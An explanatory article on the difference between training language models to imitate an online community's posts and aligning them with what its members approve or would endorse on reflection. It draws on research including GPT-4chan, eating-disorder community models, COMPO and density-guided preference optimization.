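# Imitating a community's posts versus serving what its members endorse

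## What is the difference between imitating a community and serving it?

Developers can train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write as members of an online community write, or they can build it to act on what those members would endorse after careful thought. The imitation succeeds if its posts could pass for real ones, while the model that serves the community succeeds if members who are informed and have had time to think are glad of what it did. The two would give similar answers to many questions and opposite answers to some.

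There are sensible reasons to fit a model to one community. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) gives the example of a question about weight loss, which calls for different answers on a medical advice forum, in a peer support group and among academics. The facts are the same in each place, but readers expect different things and could be hurt by different things. Researchers use "alignment" for making an AI system's behaviour fit human aims or values, and "community alignment" for doing so with one group of people. They must still decide which facts about the group the model should fit.

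### What a language model learns from a forum

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Training compares the model's predictions with the actual next words in a body of text, or corpus, and adjusts the weights to make those words slightly more probable. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

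*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides the usual training process into three stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and it picks up the structure of language and its general abilities. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller corpus suited to a particular purpose. In the alignment stage, they adjust the model towards human preferences and safety requirements.

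The simplest way to get a platform-mimicking model, one that writes as a forum's posters do, is to fine-tune it on the forum's archive. The training then measures error only by how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, so a post that its author regretted the next morning counts as much as one the author would still endorse. Developers can instead apply the same procedure only to popular posts, or to replies that members chose after a long discussion, and the model will shift towards whatever the chosen text has in common. Developers have to choose the target separately, because improving the training does not settle what the target should be.

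### Who counts as the community

Much of the research uses Reddit, where users create forums called subreddits, post links, questions, pictures or text, comment underneath, and vote posts and comments up or down (*No Community Can Do Everything*, 2022). Teams of volunteer moderators curb abuse and keep discussion on topic. They also set the rules, recruit other moderators and take part themselves, as Weld, Leibmann and colleagues note in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024). According to *Reading the Room* (2026), online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a post without explaining what was wrong with it. A model trained on the surviving archive therefore learns from the results of those decisions without seeing the reasons for them.

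Posters write most of what is in a community's archive, while lurkers read and seldom or never write. *Lurking in Social Networks* (2014) reports that lurkers are the majority and warns that their silence biases any picture of the community. They may want the same things as posters. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) reports that both groups come to get information and answers. Many lurkers probably vote, as *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) points out about Reddit, so they are not wholly invisible.

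People who have left are harder to see. *A Community Membership Life Cycle Model* (2010) describes passive members as silent supporters who are likely to quit when their interest fades. Once they quit, they leave no new traces, but someone who left because the forum's advice hurt them may know more about it than anyone still posting.

### Four things to fit a model to

A developer who wants to fit a model to such a group has at least four targets to choose from.

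- What members post. This is descriptive imitation: the standard is what people in fact write, whatever they think of it.
- What members approve of. The evidence here consists of acceptance signals, the traces of approval that ordinary use leaves behind, such as an upvote, a reply, or the fact that a post is still up.
- What members say they value when somebody asks them, or when they write it down as a rule. These are stated values.
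- What members would endorse on reflection. An endorsed value is, roughly, one that a member would still stand by after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. Philosophers disagree about how to fill in that "roughly".

The evidence gets harder to get further down the list. Millions of posts are available, but there is no downloadable dataset of the values members endorse.

In an invented forum for amateur runners, posters boast of training through injury. Members upvote the boasts and jokes, and the rules forbid medical advice. When asked about their injuries a year later, members say they wish someone had told them to rest. The parts of this example are ordinary. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label the good qualities of 16,000 highly upvoted comments. They found humour in all 80 subreddits of their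 2016 sample and in 79 of the same 80 in 2022. They also quote a real forum rule against giving or requesting clinical advice.

Now a newcomer with a race in a month writes that their shin has hurt for two weeks and asks whether to keep training.

A model that copies the posts would most likely answer with a boast, because that is how most posters answer: "Ran my first marathon on a shin like that. Tape it and get out there." But if one poster in twenty urges rest, a faithful imitation would urge rest in about one reply out of twenty, so the advice the newcomer gets would depend on luck.

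If the developer chose approval as the target, the dull posts would drop out and the popular ones would stay. The reply would become shorter, funnier and probably more reckless, such as "Shins are a suggestion." The occasional sober answer, which never earned many votes, would almost disappear. Targeting approval would therefore make the advice worse on this forum, though it would improve the advice on a forum whose members upvote careful answers.

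If the model followed the community's stated values, as expressed in the rule, it would decline to comment on the shin and suggest a doctor or physiotherapist. That response is safe and somewhat useful. But the rule came from moderators, who may have been thinking of cranks and miracle cures, and a survey of members might reveal other stated values, such as toughness.

A model that acted on the values members endorse would tell the newcomer to stop running on the shin, get it examined and skip the race if necessary. The evidence for this, the answers from a year later, is imperfect. Runners whose shins healed anyway may have had no regret to report, and those who gave up running may never have seen the question.

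On a strict reading, "rest it" is medical advice, so the reply members would endorse breaks the forum's rule, and a developer cannot always satisfy both. Tone need not create such a conflict. A model can tell the newcomer to rest in the forum's own voice, with a joke about shins, and members might well prefer that. But a developer who takes a convincing voice as evidence of good advice is making a mistake, and easy questions will not reveal it. All four models would probably agree on how to lace a running shoe, so a test full of such questions could not show which target a model had met.

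### Is and ought in a parking garage

Social psychologists have terms for part of this difference. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, what most of them approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. But people follow injunctive norms because of the prospect of social sanctions, and descriptive norms because they think, "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do."

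Their experiments used litter to separate the norms. In a hospital's parking garage, the experimenters either cleaned the floor or scattered handbills and other litter on it. They tucked a handbill under every car's windscreen wiper, made sure there were no bins, and secretly watched 139 returning drivers. Drivers dropped the handbill on the ground 11% of the time in the clean garage and 41% in the littered one, although the same widely held norm against littering applied in both. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the driver, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. Cialdini and colleagues attribute this to the accomplice drawing the driver's attention to the floor, and so to what everybody else had done there. If drivers had simply copied the accomplice, littering would have risen in the clean garage too. It fell there from 14% to 6%, though the drop was too small to be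 statistically reliable.

A similar dip appeared on a path in an amusement park, where 18% of visitors littered when the path was clean and 10% when a single handbill lay on it. Again, the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, cites a 2021 replication in which the state of the setting still mattered, but one piece of litter could be enough to lead people to break the norm. So the effect of a dirty floor looks solid, but a single handbill may not reduce littering. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports follow-up experiments in which drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while the descriptive norm had a much less general effect.

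Like litter on the garage floor, a forum's archive shows newcomers what people commonly do. The running forum's archive is full of boasts, and a newcomer who reads them infers how runners treat a sore shin. A model that posts more boasts would presumably strengthen that impression. Votes and removals give some information about the injunctive norm, which is what members approve of, and written rules give more.

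Endorsed values are different from both descriptive and injunctive norms. An injunctive norm is what a group approves of now, and the group can later decide it was wrong. The runners, for example, may have sincerely believed that people should train through pain, then changed their minds after injuries put them on crutches for a winter.

### Where the four targets sit on Gabriel's list

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind treats the question of targets more generally and distinguishes six things that an AI system might align with. The abstract uses "ideal preferences" and the body uses "informed preferences or desires" for the same idea. The last column of the table below matches the six with the four community targets. This matching is a rough extension of Gabriel's work, because he wrote mainly about one person and one AI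 system.

| Gabriel's target | What the system does | Nearest community target |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it to do | Stated values, where members have made them into rules |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Stated values |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | What members approve of |
| Informed (ideal) preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Endorsed values |
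| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | None |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Stated or endorsed values, depending on how far members have reflected |

The table has no row for what members post. Posts don't fit under revealed preferences, even though posting is behaviour. A runner who posts a boast reveals a wish to post boasts, and perhaps to look tough, but hardly a wish for strangers to run on injured shins. A system that aimed at revealed preferences would try to work out what people wanted and help them get it, whereas an imitation only produces more of the behaviour.

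Interests have no counterpart among the four because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. A physiotherapist could judge what is best for the shin without consulting any members. In the shin example, the physiotherapist's judgment matches the members' considered view. The two would differ over a runner who knew the risk of a fracture and, on reflection, would accept it for one particular race.

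Gabriel notes that data on revealed preferences are available and that a system that watches behaviour can respond to situations as they arise. The objections are stronger. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so the inference is unreliable. People also choose things that harm them, for reasons that include ignorance and addiction, and people who have had little adapt by wanting less. In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but someone has to correct the choices people actually make, which requires more than observation. A rational, well-informed person may also still want something harmful.

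These objections rest on an argument about facts and values. Gabriel holds that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or already believe, because they could be mistaken. Inference from large bodies of human writing therefore cannot solve the alignment problem by itself. The argument applies to posts and votes, and also to surveys, since they record what people already believe. Gabriel still thinks it may be prudent to align AI with a community's shared ideals, because they help the community cooperate and hold together.

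### What researchers have meant by "community alignment"

AI researchers often confuse the targets on Gabriel's list, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Work on communities has a related problem because it uses similar labels for different targets.

Gerard and Volkova use "community-grounded alignment" to mean fit with what a community accepts, which they infer from the replies that survive moderation and draw engagement. They warn that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) test "community-level alignment" with Reddit data from 6,919 communities. Some of their tasks have a model predict which reply a community's votes favoured, or how the votes were spread. Another has it write a reply that matches the community's preferences,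 tone and habits of language. Their term therefore covers both what a community approves of and how its members post. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the abstract of a persuasion experiment on Reddit, uses "Community Aligned" for a model fine-tuned on comments that had changed somebody's mind, to match the forum's writing style and implicit norms.

Other researchers start by asking people. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process for working out, in dialogue with community members, the dimensions on which to judge a model, and reports trying it with two populations. This approach is much closer to members' stated values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset called Community Alignment. Its 233,319 comparisons come from people in five countries choosing between replies written by a model, not from an online forum.

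The closest work on endorsed values concerns human values in general. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a language model to interview people about what mattered to them in particular situations, such as advising someone considering an abortion, and then reconciled the answers into a training target. The highest-ranked values often came from people who had been in the situation themselves.

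## How is a model trained to write like a community, and how is success measured?

What members post is the easiest of the four targets to train for, because a developer can use the same archive for training and testing and does not have to ask members any questions. The developer trains the model on most of the posts, holds back the rest, and checks how closely the model's writing resembles the posts it has not seen.

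### From archive to training pairs

In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) released a set of tools for the whole process and tried them on 112 subreddits about well-being in cities. They collected 152,761 posts and about 16 million comments from January 2022 to April 2026.

Researchers then clean the data, which changes whom the model can imitate. The tools skip private, adult and very small subreddits, and they can replace usernames with codes and remove links and personal names. Ghaffari and colleagues also kept only users who had commented at least ten times and in at least two of the subreddits, which left 301,429 people. Someone who had commented for years in only one of these subreddits did not count towards any community.

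The researchers grouped the same users into communities in five ways: by subreddit, by overlap in the forums they used, by similarity of what they wrote, by a combination of overlap and similarity, and by who replied to whom.

They then turned the comments into training examples. Each one contains an instruction naming the community, a post with some of the discussion beneath it, and the reply a member wrote. The model has to predict the reply from everything before it.

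The researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1, a small model with about three billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of extra weights, called an adapter, on 80% of the examples. The model then wrote its own replies to conversations from the held-back examples, and the researchers compared these with the real replies.

### What the training converges on

A language model is usually trained to lower its average cross-entropy loss on the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the documentation of an open language model, names this objective. For each token in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token beforehand. The loss is close to zero if that probability was near one and large if it was near zero.

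A toy forum shows where this leads. Suppose every reply to an injured runner is a single word, "run" 95% of the time and "rest" 5% of the time. If the model gives "run" a probability of p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

An undecided model, with p = 0.5, has a loss of 0.69. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.24, because each rare "rest" adds a lot to the loss. The lowest loss, 0.20, comes at p = 0.95, where the slope of the curve is zero. So the model scores best by matching the forum's proportions, and it cannot improve its score by being more sensible than the forum or by always siding with the majority.

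The same holds for any number of possible continuations. Write D(y) for how often continuation y follows a given context in the corpus, and p(y) for the model's probability. Then

L = −Σ D(y) ln p(y) = H(D) + KL(D‖p)

H(D), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the posts are, and no model can reduce it. KL(D‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ D(y) ln(D(y)/p(y)). Because ln z is at most z − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ D ln(p/D), is at most Σ p − Σ D, which is zero. The divergence therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only when p and D are identical, so the loss is lowest only when the model matches the distribution of the corpus.

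That distribution is a mixture of what individual members write. If member m wrote a share w_m of the posts, and q_m is the distribution of that member's own posts, then

D = Σ w_m q_m

Suppose ten members of the running forum wrote 100 replies about injuries. One of them wrote 55 and always said "run". The other nine wrote five each and always said "rest". A perfect imitation says "run" 55% of the time, though nine of the ten members advise rest. A member's weight on any question is their share of the replies to questions of that kind, so a member who dominates the injury threads dominates the model's advice on injuries, even if they rarely post elsewhere. Lurkers have a weight of zero because they don't post.

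Real models stop short of the minimum, whether the corpus holds every post or only the popular ones. Ghaffari and colleagues went through their data once, which leaves much of the original model in place. The settings used to pick words from the finished model also affect its replies. Ghaffari and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. In the toy forum, this would cut "rest" from 5% of replies to about 1.5%. They also sampled only from the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, a common way to avoid gibberish, and "rest" would then never appear. Real replies differ over many tokens, so the effect is seldom that clear-cut, but both settings favour what the majority writes over what a minority writes, even in a perfectly trained model.

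### GPT-4chan and the truthfulness score

The best-known forum model followed this recipe with few additions. According to The Gradient (2022), the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan in June 2022, after also letting it post on the live board it imitated. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion weights, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the website 4chan. Users can post on /pol/ without an account, and moderators do very little. The training posts came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), an archive of 134,529,233 posts covering three and a half years. The model card, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, gives the intended use as "to reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data", which is what a model does when its cross-entropy loss is at its minimum.

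By that standard, Kilcher thought the model was very good, but also horrible, because it resembled a board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. Kilcher also claimed in the video that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (quoted in Fortune, 2022), which is a separate matter from resemblance.

GPT-4chan was tested on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions, many of them built around popular misconceptions. In the version with one correct option per question, it scored slightly higher than GPT-J. *TruthfulQA* found that larger models tended to do worse on the benchmark. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) attributes this to larger models being better at imitating their training text, in which people repeat misconceptions.

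*Scaling Language Models* reports that random guessing would score 22.6% on that version. The Gradient notes that GPT-J and GPT-4chan both scored below chance. A model that scores below chance because it has learned common misconceptions can improve by forgetting them and answering more randomly. The article suggests that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised the score further.

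GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a true but irrelevant reply passes. An automatic judge with no prior exposure to the board's style scored the answers, which adds more doubt. The result shows that fine-tuning changed the model's answers, but not that the model learned any facts from the board. It also shows a weakness in the benchmark, which Kilcher admitted, according to Fortune.

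A later attempt had the opposite result. frzr-labs trained *Yotsuba* on a cleaned version of the same archive, starting from Qwen 2.5, a newer and much stronger base model. The model's score on another version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.33 to 48.54. Its developers attribute the drop to the conspiracy theories and satire in the posts. They may be partly right, but the model also lost 8.52 points on a mathematics test, which conspiracy theories hardly explain, so some of the drop could be general damage from the training. *Yotsuba* and GPT-4chan were tested on different versions of TruthfulQA, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, the contrast fits The Gradient's explanation, since Qwen 2.5 had more ability to lose in training.

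The Yotsuba developers trained their model on text alone, although many threads on the board begin with an image. The model therefore learned from many conversations about pictures it never received, and the developers suspect this makes its writing less coherent. Any forum archive can have this problem.

A model "trained on 4chan" is not always trained on /pol/. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, presents two later models trained mostly on posts from 2023, with /pol/ left out, so they imitate different people despite having nearly the same name as the earlier model.

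### Measuring the resemblance

If the aim is to match the corpus, success means the model's output is close to it. Ghaffari and colleagues measured this closeness in nine ways. The table gives results on five of these measures for the unchanged Granite model and two of the fine-tuned versions.

| Measure | What it compares | Unchanged model | Users grouped by subreddit | Users grouped by similar writing |
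|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | How well the model predicts real replies | 57.99 | 38.29 | 48.95 |
| Sentiment divergence (lower is better) | The mix of positive and negative tone | 0.302 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | Generated text as a whole with real text as a whole | 0.025 | 0.079 | 0.205 |
| BERTScore (higher is better) | The meaning of generated replies with that of real ones | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
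| Community-F1 (higher is better) | Whether a classifier can tell which community the model is imitating | Not applicable | 0.262 | 0.132 |

Perplexity is the cross-entropy loss on another scale. A perplexity of 38 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 38 equally likely tokens.

Fine-tuning clearly brought the model closer to the posts in predictability and tone, but other measures gave conflicting results. Text from the version trained on subreddits was the easiest to match to a particular community, at 2.6 times the rate of chance, but overall it looked the least like real text among the five fine-tuned versions. Ghaffari and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sounding like a particular community and sounding natural. Some of it may come from how the communities were grouped. Groups based on similar writing were closer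 to each other in content than subreddits were, so a classifier would have had more trouble telling them apart regardless of the model.

The oddest result is that the unchanged model scored best on BERTScore. Fine-tuning made the replies sound more like the forum's but slightly less like what members had said in those conversations. None of the nine measures covers whether a reply was true or helped anyone.

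Work on other platforms also finds a partial resemblance between model-written and human posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared human tweets with tweets from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were too long, had too many hashtags, and lacked the links and mentions of other users that people include. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap on almost every linguistic feature.

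In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), researchers used five methods, including fine-tuning, to adapt nine downloadable models to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. This narrowed the gap between the models' output and human writing, but the two remained clearly distinguishable. Emotional expression was one of the main giveaways. Larger models were no more convincing, and models already trained to follow instructions were less convincing than their counterparts without that training. The newest models might well do better.

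A deeper problem with measures that compare whole bodies of text is that a model can score well on them even if it says the right things in the wrong contexts. The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model matches the community in every context.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, used 207 subreddits and 2,166 news articles about the COVID-19 pandemic. They prompted two of Google's Gemini models, without fine-tuning them, to comment on each article as a member of the subreddit would. They then compared each comment's attitude and tone with those of up to five of the most upvoted real comments. In one setting the models got only the article. In another they also got the subreddit's name, and in a third its description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step.

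Information about the community made the models' overall picture of each subreddit much more accurate but did little to improve their accuracy on individual articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without knowing the subreddit, 62% with the name, and 60% with the description and reasoning. Copying the attitude of the top real comment would have scored 68%, and picking an attitude at random would have scored 40%.

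Sarcasm shows how both findings can hold. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments were sarcastic 37% of the time without information about the community, and 22% of the time with the fullest information. Yet the share of its comments whose tone matched any real comment on the same article also fell, from 36% to 31%, so the model matched the community's overall rate of sarcasm without matching when the community was sarcastic.

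### When reproducing harm counts as success

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024, revised 2025), Chu, He and colleagues define a model's alignment with a community as how closely its output resembles the community's posts. They applied this definition to communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promotes eating disorders.

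They wanted to identify communities that might be putting members at risk, so that moderators and public health workers could respond. They judged it impractical and possibly unethical to give members a clinical questionnaire.

Researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023 by searching for terms linked to eating disorders, dieting and criticism of diet culture. An algorithm grouped users who often retweeted each other into clusters, which the researchers then sorted into six communities. Because membership was based on retweets, some users may never have thought of themselves as part of a community.

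For each community, the researchers removed retweets, comments, links, hashtags and emojis, and kept up to 10,000 tweets with the lowest perplexity according to a model of ordinary Twitter language. They used low perplexity as a sign of quality. This probably removed a lot of spam and garbled text, but it also favours tweets that are predictable to an outsider, and the researchers note that communities that discuss eating disorders often use coded language to avoid moderators.

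Tweets don't come with prompts, so the researchers paired each one with a prompt picked at random from a set of 20, such as "What would you tweet?" They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on each community's tweets, and mixed in 52,000 general examples of instructions and answers so that the model could still do other things.

The fine-tuned models then wrote tweets on 27 topics. The researchers discarded any generated tweet that was too similar to a real one, so that copied tweets would not count as successful imitation. As a baseline, they gave the original Llama 3 a prompt containing 250 of the community's tweets and asked it to write more.

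An annotator who knew these communities well compared 300 pairs of tweets, one produced by fine-tuning and one by prompting, and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet the better match in 248. This is a strong preference, but it comes from one person. It shows that fine-tuning beat prompting, but because both tweets in every pair were machine-written, it doesn't show whether members would have taken them for their community's own.

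Automatic tests mostly gave similar results. A classifier trained to tell which community a real tweet came from scored 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the baseline's. For most communities, the fine-tuned models' tweets were also closer to the originals in emotional tone and toxicity. The table shows the screening results and a measure of distance in meaning, which has one clear failure.

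| Community | Tweets used for training | Distance from real tweets, prompted model | Distance from real tweets, fine-tuned model | Screening score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 45.0 |
| Keto and diet | 10,000 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 33.3 |
| Weight loss drugs | 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.99 | 16.7 |
| Body image | 3,300 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 15.0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 10,000 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 13.3 |
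| Anti-eating-disorder | 2,900 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 13.3 |

The screening scores come from a questionnaire that clinicians use to detect the risk of an eating disorder. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. A higher score means more concern about weight and shape. The study also used three other signs of high risk from the questionnaire, and the models of the pro-eating-disorder and keto communities met all three.

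The order is plausible, at least at the two ends, but nobody gave the questionnaire to the members, so there are no human scores to check it against. Taking the most common answer also hides any minority, such as people in the pro-eating-disorder community who want to recover. By the study's own measure, the model used for the weight loss drugs result was further from the real tweets than the prompted model.

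Chu and colleagues treated harmful content as something the model should reproduce. Two experts labelled a sample of real and generated tweets as harmful or not, and a model did well if its share of each kind of harmful tweet was close to the community's. This evidence is thin, because the experts agreed only moderately and 41 of the 360 tweets were placed in a harmful category. Still, under this measure, the model of the pro-eating-disorder community would have received a lower alignment score if it had begun urging people to see a doctor.

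This is the right standard for diagnosis, since a model that left out the harmful posts would hide what the researchers were looking for. A model that reproduces those posts would be a terrible adviser for the same community, but its alignment score would not show that. The researchers restricted access to their code because it could be misused.

### Training on a summary of opinion

Much the same team tried a method that puts less weight on how members write and more on what they think. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit comments from five political and three diet-related subreddits. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each subreddit that discussed it. GPT-4o wrote three open questions and two multiple-choice ones, along with predicted answers for members of each subreddit. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on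 the open questions and tested them on multiple-choice questions from held-out batches.

This replaces the corpus with another model's summary of it. The answers are short and grammatical, so they lose most of the forum's voice. They also lose most of the range of members' views, because each subreddit gets a single answer to each question, however divided its members are.

With four options per question, chance is 25%. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4o's answers 60.2% of the time on politics and 69.2% on diet. When given 300 relevant comments, the original model scored only 21.7% and 27.6%, partly because it often wrote something irrelevant instead of choosing an option. When simply told which subreddit to answer for, it scored 61.6% and 65.8%. The original model evidently already contained a good deal of information about these forums, and fine-tuning added little.

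To check GPT-4o's answers, He and colleagues had seven people who knew the subject areas search the subreddits and answer a sample of the questions. GPT-4o's answers matched theirs between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the subreddit, with the lowest figure for a support forum for people with eating disorders. He and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems generous when the answers serve as the standard for everything else. They also admit that using GPT-4o to write both the training data and the test could inflate the scores.

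As a check, the researchers posted their questions in the subreddits for members to answer. Moderators removed the posts immediately, and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts.

### Habits of handling uncertainty

A model that imitates a community may have learned only its vocabulary, tone and familiar opinions. The best evidence that a model can learn more comes from *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (Gerard, Chang and Volkova, 2025), which studies epistemic stance, a community's habitual way of dealing with uncertain information. One community may tend to dispute a report or look for another explanation, while another suspends judgment or asks for evidence.

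The study compared Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal Americans on Twitter. Experts worked out the typical responses to three events, which were the Russian army's massacre of civilians in Bucha, the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol, and the 2024 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. On Bucha, for example, many Russian bloggers called the evidence staged or pointed to official denials, while Ukrainian bloggers described the physical evidence and condemned the killers.

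A model might reproduce these responses only because it memorized what each side said about Bucha. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on posts from before the event, then suppressed what the models had learned about it. They gave a model texts about Bucha and about similar events, and used the difference to find the attention heads (components that pass information between words) most closely tied to Bucha. They then turned those heads almost off.

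Before the suppression, the model correctly filled in 92.3% of the blanks in sentences about Bucha. Afterwards it filled in 1.3% correctly, while still getting 98.0% right on unrelated facts. When asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, it described a town in Austria with a castle.

The researchers then showed the models descriptions of the events with the identifying details removed, and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the mix of responses with the real community's. The measure is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Averaged over the six pairings of event and community, the fine-tuned models scored 0.11, against 0.08 for models that still had the facts. A model fitted to the opposing community scored 0.30, and one fitted to no community scored 0.44. The fine-tuned models therefore stayed close to the right community's mix of responses with almost no information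 about the event.

It seems unlikely that they were just recalling old posts about it. Gerard and colleagues accept that some knowledge may have survived the suppression, but none of their tests brought any out.

The source of these habits is less clear. The study also tested a one-line instruction to act as, for example, a pro-Russian military blogger, without giving the model any posts from the community. This scored 0.13, almost as good as fine-tuning. The models must have learned most of what they needed in their original training, as Llama 3.1 seems to have done with the subreddits. What they learned might be a detailed understanding of how these bloggers reason or a stereotype that happens to fit. Both sides in a war are also easy to caricature, so a forum of runners or gardeners would be a harder test.

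Gerard and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, whose models were right about communities overall but wrong about individual articles. Gerard and colleagues mostly measured the mix of responses to one big, divisive event, where knowing a community's general habits helps a lot. Predicting how a subreddit will react to an ordinary news story requires more than knowing those habits.

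A model that reproduces a community's habits of reasoning also reproduces its errors, which matters to a developer who wants to serve that community. The killings in Bucha took place, yet a model that dismissed the reports in the Russian bloggers' usual proportions scored well. Because it was fitted to those bloggers, it would presumably treat reports of another massacre the same way.

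## Do upvotes and other signs of approval show what members value?

A developer can train a model towards replies that members upvoted or answered, or that moderators left up, rather than have it copy everything posters write. This seems closer to what members value, but how close depends on why people vote and reply as they do, and a vote is recorded without the reason for it.

### From votes to training

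Approval data usually consists of pairs of replies to the same post, one of which was better received. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, built about 1.4 million such pairs from 187 subreddits. Early comments collect more votes because they are visible for longer, so *COMPO* keeps a pair only when the higher-scoring reply was posted later and has at least twice the other's score. The timing rule comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, an older collection of Reddit pairs. The rule addresses the head start but not other effects that can inflate a score, such as readers upvoting whatever others have already upvoted.

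Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on the winning comments. They then trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both halves of each pair. If y₊ is the winning reply and y₋ the losing one, the loss for the pair is

L = −ln σ(β ln[p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β ln[p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the winning reply becomes more likely than it was at the start and the losing reply less likely. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and a small β allows large changes.

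DPO affects a model quite differently from copying posts. In the toy forum, a model trained on the posts says "run" 95% of the time and "rest" 5%. Suppose "run" got the better score in three out of four pairs. The DPO loss is then lowest when σ gives 0.75, which requires the odds of "run" against "rest" to grow by a factor of 3^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 3^10, or about 59,000, so odds of 19 to 1 become more than a million to 1. In practice training stops long before that, but a three-to-one split in approval still pushes the model towards giving one answer every time.

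If the votes had favored "rest" three to one, the same calculation would have given "rest" as the answer almost every time, even though only one reply in twenty recommends it.

Kumar and colleagues also put the subreddit's name in front of each post, so that one model could learn different preferences for different forums. Human raters favoured this version in 46.5% of comparisons and a version trained without the names in 37.1%. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But raters were asked which reply would get more upvotes, not which was better. Only 58% of them used the subreddit even occasionally, and raters from outside the community prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. So the names probably made the model better at earning votes, as judged largely by people with little stake in the forum.

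### Density instead of votes

Many communities have no labelled pairs, and asking members of an eating disorder support group to grade replies could distress them. Gerard and Volkova designed density-guided response optimization (DGRO), a four-step method for producing pairs without labels.

1. An encoder, which is a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, places each reply the community has accepted as a point in space. Replies with similar meanings land near each other.
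2. For a new post, the program finds the 150 earlier posts with the most similar embeddings and collects the replies to them.
3. It gives each candidate reply to the new post a density score, which is high if many of those earlier replies lie close to it.
4. It labels the denser of two candidates "preferred" and the other "dispreferred", and trains the model on such pairs with DPO.

The density score uses a kernel K, a function that shrinks with distance:

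density(x) = (1/k) Σ K(x, xⱼ), where K(x, xⱼ) = exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2b²)

In this formula, x is the candidate's embedding, the xⱼ are the embeddings of the k earlier replies, and the bandwidth b controls how quickly an earlier reply's contribution shrinks with its distance from x. An earlier reply at the same point as x adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of b adds 0.61, and one at 3b adds about 0.01. A candidate therefore scores well if many people have written something close to it in similar situations.

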